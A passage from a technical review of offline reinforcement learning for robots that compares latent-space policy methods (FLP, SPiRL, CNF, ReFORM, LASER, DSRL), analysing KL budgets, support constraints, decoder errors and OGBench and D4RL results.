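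The flow is invertible, so the KL divergence between two distributions of latents equals the KL divergence between the resulting distributions of actions. Where the flow stretches space, it lowers the action densities of the policy and the prior by the same factor. KL divergence depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so the factor cancels.

FLP's penalty also doesn't depend on how far apart two kinds of action are. FQL, an earlier method, penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the action a flow would produce from the same noise, so moving to a distant cluster of actions incurs a large penalty even if the data cover both clusters. Xia and Sun compared the two methods on a problem with two-dimensional actions and plotted the decoded actions. FLP's policy moved between clusters and stayed where there were data, while FQL's either remained in its original cluster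 or put actions in the sparse space between them. This is direct evidence about decoded actions, but only from a toy problem.

The results for the robot tasks are success rates. For OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks for offline learning, the table shows the average over five tasks in each environment.

| Environment | FQL | Best of ten earlier methods | FLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 79% | 81% | 75% |
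| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 9% | 26% | 25% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 58% | 60% | 72% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 4% | 11% | 13% |
| Four-legged robot, football | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| Arm, one cube | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| Arm, two cubes | 29% | 29% | 69% |
| Arm, mixed scene | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| Arm, 3×3 puzzle | 30% | 30% | 32% |
| Arm, 4×4 puzzle | 17% | 29% | 20% |

FLP averages 53% and FQL 44%, and nearly half of that difference comes from the two-cube tasks. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) later averaged 74.8 over ten categories of the same benchmark, against 52.3 for the next-best method in its comparison. It trains the flow itself, penalising departures from the recorded actions, instead of training a policy in the flow's latent space.

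Xia and Sun then let FLP continue learning online, with the decoder still frozen and the settings unchanged. On one 4×4 puzzle task, success rose from 11% to 99%. The frozen decoder must already have been able to produce the right actions, so a better decoder wouldn't have prevented the offline failure. The offline policy had been choosing the wrong latents, probably because the critic was wrong, which is a failure of the fifth link.

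The exact KL penalty applies to the Gaussian policy, but the robot acts on whichever of four draws from that policy the critic rates highest. If 1% of the policy's draws decode badly and the critic overrates them, the chosen latent is bad about 4% of the time. Four draws gave the best and most stable results. Xia and Sun suggest that eight or sixteen draws may push the policy further from the data.

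### Decoding cannot increase the divergence

SPiRL's latent penalty is an upper bound on how far the actions have moved, but not an exact measure, because the decoder is not invertible. The bound follows from the data-processing inequality, under which processing samples from two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart (Luccioli, 2025, *Information theory in Lean*).

The proof for latents is short. Draw latents from the policy or from the prior, and pass them through the same decoder. The divergence between the two joint distributions of latents and actions can be split in two ways:

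KL(latents) + KL(actions given latents) = KL(actions) + KL(latents given actions).

The second term on the left is zero because the same decoder produces the actions in both cases. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the divergence between the actions is at most the divergence between the latents. If the decoder is invertible, each action has only one possible latent, so the last term is also zero and the two divergences are equal.

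The bound can be loose with a VAE. If the decoder ignores one latent coordinate, shifting the policy's mean two standard deviations along it adds 2 nats to the penalty without changing the actions.

This bound requires the policy and the prior to share a decoder. Tirumala and colleagues give a more general bound that allows separate decoders and adds the divergence between the decoders to the total. *P3* (2026) applies this kind of bound to robot policies whose encoder and decoder both change during training. LAPO's decoder also keeps changing, so limiting its latents would not by itself limit how far its actions move during training.

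*Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019) extends the bound to a latent that stays fixed for several steps, as in SPiRL. In that case, 5 nats is the limit for a whole skill. But divergences add up over an episode. A policy that departs from the prior by 0.5 nats at each of 100 decisions can produce trajectories 50 nats away from the prior's, and some may lead to states the data never covered.

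### From the decoder to the data

The inequality compares the policy's actions with what the decoder would produce from random draws of the prior. Call that distribution β̂ and the behaviour policy β. The divergence from the real data is

KL(π ‖ β) = KL(π ‖ β̂) + E[log β̂(a | s) − log β(a | s)], with *a* drawn from π.

A latent penalty limits only the first term. The second term measures how much more often the decoder produces the policy's chosen actions than the behaviour policy did.

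This second term can be the larger one. In the two-Gaussian test from LAPO, 0.38% of prior draws decoded to the empty middle, about 13,000 times the share in the data. A policy that chose only middle actions, in the same proportions as the decoder, would have a KL divergence of 5.6 nats from the decoder's distribution. The decoder's error would add ln 13,000, or 9.5 nats, for a total divergence of 15 nats from the data. If the middle had zero probability in the data, the policy's divergence from the data would be infinite, but the penalty would still be 5.6 nats.

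Xia and Sun's equation has the behaviour policy on one side, which is correct only if the flow has learned the data perfectly. They acknowledge that the equation's exactness depends on a well-trained flow. If the flow were perfect, the latents of the recorded actions would follow a standard Gaussian, with no holes, and engineers could test this by running the flow backwards.

A flow from a Gaussian, like a VAE's decoder, has to put some probability in the gap between separate clusters, as *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) explains. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) proves that a flow can approach such data arbitrarily closely only by stretching or squeezing space without limit. Invertibility makes the bound tight, but the bad region between clusters remains.

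In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) tested PARROT, a normalizing flow trained on safe robot grasps, on held-out examples that included unsafe actions. PARROT gave many of the unsafe actions high likelihood, even though its training data contained none. Staying close to PARROT's distribution would therefore do little to keep a policy away from those actions.

Slack and colleagues added unsafe examples to the training data and penalised the flow for giving them high likelihood. Policies using this flow succeeded more often and committed fewer safety violations. But this fix requires people to label unsafe behaviour, and datasets of ordinary recordings often lack such labels. Theorems about agents held close to a learned imitator must also account for this same gap between the imitator and the people it imitates.

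### What a bad region costs

The KL penalty doesn't depend on which latents the decoder was trained on. If a Gaussian policy has standard deviation 1 and its mean is a distance *m* from the centre of a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty is m²/2 nats, so a shift of two standard deviations gives a penalty of 2 nats. The penalty is the same in every direction, even if the shift moves the policy to latents the decoder was rarely trained on.

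Such a shift can change the actions a lot. Only 2.3% of the prior's draws lie more than two standard deviations from the mean in a given direction, compared with half of the shifted policy's draws. If that region were a hole, a divergence of 2 nats would be enough to put half of the policy's draws in it.

Narrowing the policy also increases the KL divergence. If the prior is a standard Gaussian, reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 adds 1.8 nats per coordinate, or 18 nats over SPiRL's ten coordinates. If SPiRL spread its 5 nats evenly over these coordinates without moving the mean, the standard deviation could fall only to about 0.4. Unlike PLAS, the policy therefore cannot concentrate on a single point. It can still concentrate on a bad region that is large enough, or one that is narrow in only a few directions.

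For any bad region, there is a minimum cost of choosing it more often than the prior does. If the region holds a share *p* of the prior's mass and the policy chooses it a share *f* of the time, then

KL ≥ f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p)).

This again follows from the data-processing inequality, applied here by recording only whether each latent is inside the region. The policy reaches the minimum KL divergence when it keeps the prior's relative probabilities among the latents inside the region and among those outside it. For LAPO's bad region, with p = 0.38%, the minimum KL divergences are as follows:

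| Share of choices in the bad region | Minimum divergence from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 2.1 |
| 100% | 5.57 |

Making one bad choice in ten adds only 0.24 nats to the KL divergence from the prior, although that is 26 times as often as the prior would make one. A robot that makes a hundred decisions per episode would then make about ten bad ones.

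A policy with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats from the prior can make up to 17% of its choices in the region. The maximum rises to 29% at 1 nat and 94% at 5 nats. A policy can come close to these limits without having an unusual shape. In the two-Gaussian test, the bad latents form a strip roughly 0.01 wide. If the strip is straight, a Gaussian policy narrow enough to put 95% of its draws inside it has a KL divergence of about 5.5 nats from the prior.

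The budget usually limits the KL divergence averaged over states. With an average of 0.5 nats, a policy could choose the bad region every time in 9% of states, possibly those where the critic is most wrong, and follow the prior everywhere else.

A KL limit still protects more than a box constraint does. But it only limits how often the agent makes bad choices, so it is useful only if the bad region is small and an occasional bad choice is tolerable.

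### Penalty weights and fixed budgets

A fixed weight α sets a price per nat and leaves the divergence to depend on the critic. If the policy can take any shape, the best one is the usual KL-constrained policy, with the latent prior in place of the behaviour policy. It is proportional to

p(z | s) · exp(Q(s, z)/α).

Tirumala and colleagues derive this form for α = 1. Suppose the critic overrates the 0.38% region by an amount *d* and scores all other latents equally. The odds of choosing the region are then e^(d/α) times the prior's odds. An overestimate of α raises the region's share of choices from 0.38% to 1%, 3α raises it to 7%, and 10α raises it to 99%.

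Only the ratio of the critic's scores to α matters. If all rewards are multiplied by ten and α stays the same, the critic's values and errors become ten times larger, and an overestimate that used to make 1% of choices bad now makes 99% of them bad. The same can happen even if the rewards stay the same, because the critic's values may grow during training. *BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) shows that these values can diverge under mild assumptions even when the policy's updates include a penalty for leaving the data.

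Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, quantify this sensitivity. They prove that the policy's divergence from the prior never falls as α shrinks, and therefore never falls as the critic's scale grows. They also show that if the critic's error is at most ε everywhere, the policy it produces is within 2ε/α nats of the one a perfect critic would produce. For an error of 0.1, the bound is 0.2 nats at α = 1 and 20 nats at α = 0.01. They describe the amplification as exponential based on a separate bound on total variation distance, but that distance cannot exceed 1, so the separate bound is uninformative for large errors.

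A fixed divergence budget avoids the problem of scale. SPiRL adjusts α to keep the divergence near a target. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes BEAR as doing the same with a different measure of distance. If all of the critic's values become ten times larger, α also becomes ten times larger and the policy stays the same.

However, a budget responds only to the critic's ranking of latents, however small the differences. Suppose all latents are equally good, but the critic slightly overrates the bad region. With a fixed weight, the policy would barely move. With a target of 0.5 nats, α keeps falling until the policy uses the whole budget, and 17% of its choices fall in the bad region. A weight is therefore safer when the critic's errors are small compared with α, and a budget is safer when those errors may grow.

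Neither one limits how far the critic's average score can depart from the real reward. Suppose a millionth of the prior's mass decodes to actions that the critic overrates by 10,000. Choosing them 1% of the time adds only 0.08 nats to the KL divergence and raises the average score by 100, with no real gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Despite a KL penalty, some policies then get arbitrarily high scores while doing no better than the model they started from. When the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty leads to real improvement. Kwa and colleagues measured reward models for language models and found errors consistent with light tails, but the errors of robot critics may be distributed differently.

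### Do budgets work in practice?

Dong and colleagues compared penalty weights with divergence budgets on robot tasks. Their method, TRQAM, isn't a latent policy because it adjusts the flow itself instead of choosing the flow's starting noise, but the same choice between a weight and a budget applies. They measure divergence over the whole path from noise to action, and this is at least as large as the divergence between the action distributions.

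With a fixed weight, an earlier method called QAM collapsed on a task in which an arm moves a can. Its success rate fell from over 80% to almost zero as the training loss passed 10²⁰. Adjusting the weight prevented the collapse, but when the adjusted penalty was only one term in the loss, a strong critic could outweigh it, and the divergence drifted well above its target of 0.1 nats. Engineers therefore need to measure the divergence as well as set a target. TRQAM builds the weight into the sampling process instead. With a budget of 0.5 nats, its measured divergence differed from that budget by 5% on average.

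TRQAM succeeded in 68% of attempts over 50 OGBench tasks, compared with 46% for the best earlier method. Its budget was tuned for each environment, between 0.5 and 4 nats, but a single budget of 0.5 nats still gave 63%. FQL's best weights for the same environments ranged from 1 to 300, but they multiply a squared distance, so the difference in range from TRQAM's budgets partly reflects the choice of distance. FLP, which penalises KL divergence, worked well with α = 1 on most of its tasks. Its sensitivity tests give the success rate at each weight but not the resulting divergence.

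The 4×4 puzzle was the exception for both FLP and TRQAM. FLP needed a different weight there, and TRQAM's success rate fell from 99% to 62% when the budget was cut from 4 nats to 0.5. A good policy for that puzzle apparently has to differ greatly from typical recorded behaviour. But if the decoder had a bad region like LAPO's, up to 81% of the policy's choices could fall in it under a budget of 4 nats.

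## CNF, ReFORM and LASER: latent spaces with hard limits

A KL budget limits how often a policy can choose bad latents but doesn't forbid any. A support constraint can forbid some latents entirely, because it requires the latent to lie where the prior has non-zero density and leaves the policy free within that region. But a Gaussian prior has non-zero density everywhere, so the constraint excludes nothing. Even a latent 20 standard deviations from the mean has a density of about 10⁻⁸⁷.

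PLAS and LAPO cut the Gaussian off at a chosen value, such as 2. Engineers have to tune that value because the Gaussian has no boundary of its own. The methods in this section instead use priors that have a boundary. CNF uses a uniform distribution on a box, ReFORM uses one on a ball, and LASER keeps ReFORM's ball but changes how the policy chooses within it.

### CNF: a uniform prior on a box

In *Let Offline RL Flow*, Akimov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem on "two moons", a toy dataset of points on two interleaved half circles. They trained one normalizing flow with a Gaussian prior and another with a uniform prior on a square, and both reproduced the moons well. When they multiplied the Gaussian latents by larger and larger factors before decoding, more and more points landed away from the moons.

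They had seen the same thing in preliminary experiments, where training latent policies to maximise the critic's score pushed the latents outward. With the uniform model, the latents can't move beyond the region used in training, because that region is the whole square.

Their method, CNF (Conservative Normalizing Flows), goes as follows:

1. Train a flow on the recorded actions, with an extra tanh layer at the latent end. All latents then fall between −1 and 1, and training fits them to a uniform distribution.
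2. Freeze the flow.
3. Train a latent policy that draws from a Gaussian and passes the draw through tanh. Decode the result into an action *ã* and compare it with the recorded action *a*, using the loss exp(A/λ) · |a − ã|.

Here A is the critic's score for *a* minus its score for *ã*, and λ is 1/3 for the walking robots. A recorded action that scores 1 point higher than the policy's action therefore gets 20 times the weight of one that matches the policy's score. This loss pulls the decoded action directly toward good recorded actions, which PLAS does not do.

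Akimov and colleagues tested a version with a Gaussian prior and unbounded latents on the HalfCheetah robot, and it scored far worse. The two kinds of flow had almost identical training and validation losses, so the Gaussian one imitated the data about as well. But those losses are computed only at the latents of recorded actions, so they don't measure what the flow does at the latents a policy chooses.

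Putting a limit back on the Gaussian version helped, but the best value depended on the data. On Walker2d, the best limit was 1 for the medium-expert data and 2 for medium-replay. On the medium data, 3 was slightly better, but the choice hardly mattered. The uniform prior did at least as well as the best limit on each dataset, with no limit to tune. CNF still needed some other tuning, including a search over network depth and batch size.

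The table gives average D4RL scores over the three walking robots. AWAC and IQL are offline methods without a latent space, and CNF uses a modified version of AWAC's loss.

| Dataset | AWAC | IQL | PLAS (rerun) | CNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 61 | 63 | 56 | 68 |
| Medium-replay | 64 | 68 | 17 | 72 |
| Medium-expert | 103 | 100 | 100 | 106 |
| All nine | 76 | 77 | 58 | 82 |

CNF had the highest score on seven of the nine datasets. (The paper's count is eight, but AWAC scored slightly higher on two.) CNF also beat LAPO's published scores on two of three mazes, 156 to 143 and 213 to 201, but lost on the smallest, 63 to 119.

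Much of CNF's lead over PLAS comes from two datasets on which PLAS failed. Akimov and colleagues ran the public PLAS code with its recommended settings, and it scored about 3 on the medium-replay data for both Hopper and Walker2d. Without those two datasets, CNF's lead shrinks from 24 points to 7. When they replaced CNF's flow with a VAE and kept the rest, HalfCheetah scores fell to about the level of PLAS, so the type of decoder matters as well as the prior.

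### Two tanh functions that cancel

CNF's box restricts the decoder less than it appears to. The policy draws an unbounded number *y* from a Gaussian and passes it through tanh to get a latent. Decoding runs the flow backwards, so the first step inverts the flow's own tanh layer and, in exact arithmetic, recovers *y*. The rest of the decoder therefore receives an unbounded Gaussian draw, as in the version that failed.

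If the other layers are the usual kind that map the whole space onto itself, then every action has a latent inside the box, including actions nobody recorded. The claim that a policy in this box should be unable to leave the training distribution is therefore too strong. The flow can, however, confine unrecorded actions to a tiny part of the box, where random draws seldom land.

CNF may have worked where the Gaussian version didn't because its prior has heavier tails. Inverting the tanh turns a uniform latent into a logistic one, which falls beyond 5 about 160 times as often as a Gaussian, so the decoder may have had more training far from the centre. Rounding may also have imposed a limit by accident, since tanh of anything above about 9 is exactly 1 in single precision. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

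Outside the two-moons example, Akimov and colleagues report only scores, so their robot results can't show whether the actions stayed near the recorded ones.

### ReFORM: a ball the latent cannot leave

*ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) bounds its latent space by drawing latents uniformly from a ball of radius √*d*, where *d* is the number of action coordinates. This is the smallest ball that contains all actions when each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. The method trains two flows.

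The first is the decoder, which learns by flow matching. Training draws a latent *z* from the ball, pairs it with a recorded action *a* and picks a random point on the straight line between them. The decoder learns to output the velocity *a* − *z* at that point. To decode a latent, it follows the learned velocities in ten steps.

Unlike a VAE's decoder, this one trains on draws from the prior, which removes one cause of latent holes. Each part of the ball receives draws in proportion to its volume, so no part is rarely sampled in training, as the corners of the PLAS box are.

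The second flow is the latent policy. It starts from a random point in the ball and moves it, again in ten steps, to a latent whose action the critic scores highly. Because the policy is a flow, it can divide its choices between separate regions of latent space, which a single Gaussian cannot do. To stop it leaving the ball, ReFORM checks every step. If the proposed point is outside, the method subtracts the part of the movement that points outward:

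z_next = ẑ − ⟨vΔt, n⟩ n.

Here *ẑ* is the proposed point, vΔt is the movement that led there, *n* is the unit vector from the centre towards *ẑ*, and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which gives the length of the movement along *n*. In a ball of radius 1, a point 0.9 from the centre that would move straight outward by 0.2 ends up back at 0.9.

Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) point out in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* that this correction differs from the continuous reflection that motivates it, which pushes a path inward at the instant it touches the boundary. The two produce different paths, but both keep the latent inside the boundary.

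### The case against penalties

Zhang and colleagues argue for a hard limit by proving weaknesses in two kinds of penalty. In their first proposition, they show that a finite KL divergence from the behaviour policy keeps the new policy within the behaviour policy's support. However, a policy can stay within that support and still have an arbitrarily large divergence.

The proof of the second half uses two Gaussians of standard deviation 1 whose means are μ apart. Their divergence is μ²/2, which has no upper bound, although both are supported on the whole real line. The example is valid, but it also shows how weak a support constraint can be. At μ = 20, the divergence is 200 nats and the two distributions barely overlap, yet the policy satisfies the constraint.

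The second proposition concerns the Wasserstein distance, which FQL's penalty controls. Some policy within the permitted distance takes actions outside the support, however small that distance is. The proof moves a little probability from just inside the edge of the support to just outside. For example, moving 1% of the probability by 0.1 changes the distance by at most 0.01. Such a policy may be harmless if nearby actions have similar effects, but it could be a serious problem if the edge of the support is the rim of the soup pot.

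### What the theorems prove

By Theorem 1, ReFORM's latent never leaves the ball. The path starts inside the ball, and each correction sets the new point to the previous point's projection onto the line along *n*, which is no farther from the centre than the previous point.

By Theorem 2, the decoded actions stay within the support of the learned imitation policy. This follows almost from the definition, since the support is the set of actions the decoder can produce from latents in the ball, and the decoded latents are all in the ball.

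The theorem doesn't involve the recorded data, so it implies that the actions are in distribution only if everything the decoder can produce from the ball lies within the behaviour policy's support. Zhang and colleagues write that the learned policy "provably avoids OOD actions" (out-of-distribution actions), but they acknowledge as a limitation that it inherits any out-of-distribution errors the imitation policy makes.

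The assumption is likely to fail wherever the data have separate clusters, because a continuous decoder maps the ball to one connected set, which includes actions between the clusters. A hard limit doesn't exclude these actions, because the support constraint allows an action the decoder produces once in a million draws as freely as its most common one. If ReFORM's decoder had a bad region like the one in LAPO's two-Gaussian test, its latent policy could choose that region in every state without violating either theorem, whereas a KL penalty would discourage this.

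ReFORM also trains a one-step copy of the decoder to avoid computing gradients through all ten steps. The copy may introduce small errors, which the theorem about the original decoder doesn't cover.

### ReFORM's experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the critic's score rises toward two opposite corners. ReFORM's decoded actions reached both corners and stayed inside the decoder's estimated support, while FQL's actions went outside it. DSRL, which trains a policy to choose a diffusion or flow model's starting noise within a box, moved toward only one corner and stopped well short of the edge. The test again compared actions with what the decoder can produce, not with the data.

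The main experiments cover 40 OGBench tasks, counting each task once per dataset. The tasks come from four environments (a four-legged robot in a large maze, an arm with one cube, an arm with two cubes, and an arm in a mixed scene), with five tasks in each. Every task has a "clean" dataset from an expert policy and a "noisy" one from a highly suboptimal policy. ReFORM uses the same settings throughout. The table shows average normalised scores, where 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest returns any method achieved.

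| Data | FQL, weight tuned on clean data | FQL, a tenth of that weight | DSRL, box tuned on clean data | ReFORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66 | 26 | 70 | 83 |
| Noisy | 33 | 70 | 36 | 78 |

FQL pulls the policy toward recorded behaviour, so it needs a strong penalty on expert data and a weak one on poor data. ReFORM did well on both without retuning, which is evidence for limiting support instead of density. But nobody had tuned the other methods for the noisy data. On the noisy maze tasks, FQL scored 0 with a penalty weight tuned on other data. When *LASER* later repeated those tasks with a much smaller weight and some other changes to training, FQL succeeded 95% of the time, slightly more often than ReFORM.

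Zhang and colleagues report that ReFORM learns more slowly than penalty methods when the data come from an expert, because it does not favor the expert's usual choices. It also takes twice as long to train as FQL.

The ReFORM paper also tested Gaussian priors with its policy on the noisy one-cube tasks. With Gaussians throughout and no limit, the agent learned nothing. The paper then kept a Gaussian prior for the decoder but confined the policy to a ball holding 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the prior's mass. The results depended strongly on the percentage, and even the best was worse than ReFORM.

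This is evidence that the limit should match the distribution the decoder trained on. With a Gaussian prior, a small ball excludes much of the recorded behaviour, while a large one includes outer regions where the decoder had less training. A uniform prior on the ball avoids this trade-off. Varying ReFORM's radius from a quarter to four times its usual size made no significant difference, since the decoder trains on whatever ball it is given.

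### LASER: false peaks inside the ball

A latent within the limit can still lead to a poor action, because the critic may be wrong about actions that are in the data. *LASER*, from largely the same group, shows this with agents that start in one of two areas at the bottom of a plane and must reach a target at the top. Each action is a velocity, and an agent stays where it is if a move would take it into a wall.

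Without a support constraint, the policy chose out-of-distribution actions and failed. With the constraint, the agents on the left moved up to a wall and got stuck, because the critic's scores just before the wall had a false peak at an upward velocity and the policy had become nearly deterministic there. Training had found the action with the highest score, but the critic had scored it incorrectly.

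A narrow policy can make such errors worse, because they feed into the critic's training targets. If the policy always picks a false peak that is 10 points too high, nearly all 10 points enter the target for the previous state. If the policy spreads its choices and picks the peak only 1% of the time, the error adds about 0.1 points.

One standard remedy, target policy smoothing, adds noise to the next action when computing the target, so that the critic learns an average value over nearby actions. This corrected the critic's scores in the wall example, but the policy remained nearly deterministic and still did badly. LASER instead rewards the policy for spreading out its actions, and with this reward the agents went around the wall.

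### The entropy bonus

LASER maximises

E[Q(s, z)] + α H(π(z | s)),

where H is the entropy of the latent policy and α sets how much spread is worth. For a fixed critic, the best policy inside the ball has a density proportional to

exp(Q(s, z)/α).

LASER's formula therefore takes account of both the height and the width of a peak. Suppose α is 0.1 and a broad region holds a tenth of the ball, while a narrow peak holds a thousandth and scores 0.3 higher. A policy that maximised the score would always choose the peak. Under LASER's formula, the peak gets only about a fifth as many choices as the broad region. If the peak scored 0.5 higher, it would get more choices than the broad region, so a large enough error in the score can still make the policy favour a narrow peak.

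The derivation rests on an identity. For any policy within a ball of volume V,

H(π) = ln V − KL(π ‖ uniform).

Maximising entropy in the ball is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the uniform distribution on it. In LASER, that uniform distribution is also the latent prior, so the entropy bonus is a KL penalty toward the prior, like the one in FLP, except that FLP's prior is Gaussian.

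The equivalence also holds for the actions. Decoding the best latent policy gives an action distribution proportional to the decoder's imitation of the data times exp(Q(s, a)/α), which is the KL-constrained policy with the imitation in place of the behaviour policy. With a uniform prior, entropy and regularisation toward recorded behaviour are therefore the same thing, although *LASER* presents them as separate. So LASER in effect keeps ReFORM's hard limit and brings back the penalty that the limit had replaced.

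To test whether the two roles can be separated, *LASER* trained a decoder on a lumpy prior in the same ball and kept the entropy bonus tied to the uniform distribution. Final success was comparable, which suggests the exact reference distribution isn't crucial, but the test covered only one two-cube task.

### Training by adjoint matching

LASER's latent policy is a flow of ten steps, and training such a flow by ordinary gradient descent means passing gradients back through every step. This is slow and can be unstable. Adjoint matching turns the problem into a series of simpler regressions:

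1. Train a reference flow that turns Gaussian noise into uniform draws from the ball.
2. Run the current latent policy from noise to a latent, adding a set amount of randomness at each step, and record the path.
3. Compute how the critic's score changes with the final latent.
4. Carry that gradient back along the recorded path, using the derivatives of the reference flow instead of the policy's.
5. At each point on the path, set a target velocity equal to the reference velocity plus a push in the direction that raises the score.
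6. Train the policy to output those target velocities, then repeat with new paths.

In theory, the process's only stable solution is the optimal distribution above. It ran 3.6 times as fast as passing gradients through the flow and gave better and steadier results on the task where *LASER* compared them.

In practice, LASER departs from the theory in two ways. Before step 4, it shrinks the largest 10% of the critic's gradients, then divides all the gradients by their average size. The division makes the weight α relative to the critic's typical gradient size, which avoids the scale problem that fixed KL weights usually have. Shrinking the largest gradients may also reduce the influence of sharp false peaks in the critic's estimates.

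The other departure is that LASER moves any latent outside the ball onto its surface. This can concentrate probability on the surface, where the entropy formula no longer holds, and *LASER* acknowledges that its optimality result doesn't directly apply to the final policy. The result also assumes a fixed critic, so it doesn't show that training the policy and critic together will converge.

### LASER's forty settings

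The main comparison uses the same 40 combinations of task and dataset as ReFORM. Each row of the table shows success rates averaged over five tasks. QAM penalises KL divergence from an imitation policy and also uses adjoint matching, but it adjusts the decoder itself and has a Gaussian prior.

| Environment and data | FQL | QAM | DSRL | ReFORM | LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, clean | 57% | 86% | 86% | 79% | 90% |
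| Maze, noisy | 95% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 93% |
| One cube, clean | 92% | 95% | 93% | 93% | 98% |
| One cube, noisy | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Two cubes, clean | 43% | 70% | 62% | 65% | 77% |
| Two cubes, noisy | 13% | 59% | 65% | 32% | 67% |
| Scene, clean | 74% | 62% | 80% | 71% | 72% |
| Scene, noisy | 31% | 46% | 67% | 43% | 69% |
| All 40 | 63% | 65% | 67% | 72% | 83% |

With its own settings fixed, LASER had the best success rate, or came within 5% of it, in 34 of the 40 combinations. Its average lead over DSRL is 16 percentage points, but most of that comes from the five noisy maze tasks on which DSRL never succeeded. On the other 35, the lead averages about 5 points.

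The differences were larger on the harder 4×4 puzzle, where LASER averaged 79%, ReFORM 42% and QAM 1% with a dataset of 100 million steps. QAM's ideal policy has the same form as LASER's, an imitation policy reweighted by the critic, so the form of the penalty can't explain the gap between the two. The bounded prior, the rescaled gradients or the choice of penalty weight might explain it.

### How much the entropy bonus helps

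*LASER* tests the entropy bonus more directly on the 20 combinations with one or two cubes. A version with the same ball but no entropy bonus succeeded 58% of the time, ReFORM 72% and LASER 86%. All three have a hard limit on the latent, so the differences come from how the policy chooses latents within that limit. However, the version without the bonus also passed gradients through the flow instead of using adjoint matching, so the bonus may not explain all of the improvement.

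ReFORM has no entropy bonus, yet it usually did better than the version without one. *LASER* attributes this to a side effect of ReFORM's boundary correction. When a step would take a latent straight out of the ball, the correction cancels the whole step, so the latent can stop well short of the boundary. In a toy problem, the latents gathered along two radii instead of reaching the boundary, where the best actions were. This lowered the score but kept the latents from collapsing onto a single point. The effect doesn't always help, and on the noisy two-cube tasks ReFORM succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 43% for the version without an entropy bonus.

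*LASER* measured how often the correction acts by counting the steps on which trained ReFORM policies would have left the ball without it. On the two-cube tasks, the rate was between 97.4% and 99.0%. Training had therefore pushed the policies against the limit almost constantly, even though the limit made that useless. This is one of the few direct measurements of where training pushes a latent policy. It suggests that a soft or badly placed limit would face the same pressure, but it doesn't show whether latents outside the ball would have decoded to unrecorded actions.

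Success also depended on the entropy weight, which *LASER* varied on one two-cube task. A higher 1/α means a weaker bonus for spreading out. On clean data, success was 50% at 1/α = 3, 78% at 5, 89% at 10, 79% at 20 and 30% at 30. On noisy data, it was 31% at 3, 81% at 10, and 83% at both 20 and 30. *LASER* suggests that noisy data cover more actions and so leave fewer false peaks in the critic, which would make the bonus less necessary.

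The default of 10 worked well across the 40 combinations, but someone had to find that value. On the clean data, making it about three times larger or smaller cut success by at least 39 percentage points. The exact figures are uncertain because each setting had only three training runs. At 1/α = 30, the standard deviation between runs was 42 points, so some runs probably succeeded while others failed almost completely.

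### Decoder errors and bad data

*LASER* repeats ReFORM's warning that the policy inherits out-of-distribution errors from the decoder. Neither paper measures how common these errors are on the robot tasks, but one ablation suggests how much they might reduce success. *LASER* trained QAM's imitation policy with 3% of the recorded actions replaced by uniformly random ones, and success on a two-cube task fell from 83% to 38%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 9%. QAM penalises rare actions and ReFORM doesn't, so a hard limit alone might do no better with a decoder trained on such data.

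Both papers suggest imitation methods with stricter support constraints and ways to detect when the decoder has produced an unfamiliar action. Detecting such actions would require comparing them with an outside reference, as *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for CQL, a method that lowers the critic's scores for unrecorded actions. On two-cube tasks, it reports both the success rate and the share of the policy's actions that fall outside a reference region based on imitation of the data. The setting that kept the most actions inside the region did not necessarily lead to the best decisions. Too strong a penalty made it harder for the critic to distinguish between candidate actions, including between well-supported and poorly supported ones.

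*LASER* also cautions that support constraints do not guarantee safe behaviour, because the dataset may contain unsafe actions. It calls for safety checks and monitoring before anyone uses such policies on physical robots.

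## DSRL and its successors: choosing the noise fed to a robot policy

ReFORM and LASER train their own decoders, so they can bound the latent space from the start. That is rarely an option when improving an existing robot policy, because many of these policies are diffusion or flow models that have already learned to decode Gaussian noise. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto et al., 2025) introduces DSRL, which leaves the existing policy unchanged and trains a small latent policy to choose its starting noise. The ReFORM and LASER papers both use DSRL as a baseline.

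### A frozen decoder and two critics

DSRL needs a sampler that adds no fresh noise during denoising, so that the state and the starting noise determine the action. The existing policy then serves as a fixed decoder, which the learning algorithm can treat as part of the robot's environment. The latent policy picks the starting noise, the decoder turns it into an action, and the robot carries out the action and receives a reward. DSRL doesn't need access to the decoder's weights, so it could improve a proprietary model over the internet.

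A simple version of DSRL trains one critic to score the noise directly. That wastes trials, because many different noise vectors may decode to nearly the same action and the robot has to learn about each of them separately. It also fails offline, since the logs contain actions but not the noise behind them. The "noise-aliasing" version solves both problems with two critics:

1. Train an action critic on the recorded actions and rewards.
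2. Draw noise from a standard Gaussian, decode it, and train a noise critic to match the action critic's score for the decoded action.
3. Train the latent policy to output noise that the noise critic scores highly.
4. If the robot can act, add its new experience to the data and repeat.

On one simulated task, this version needed about half as many samples as the simple one.

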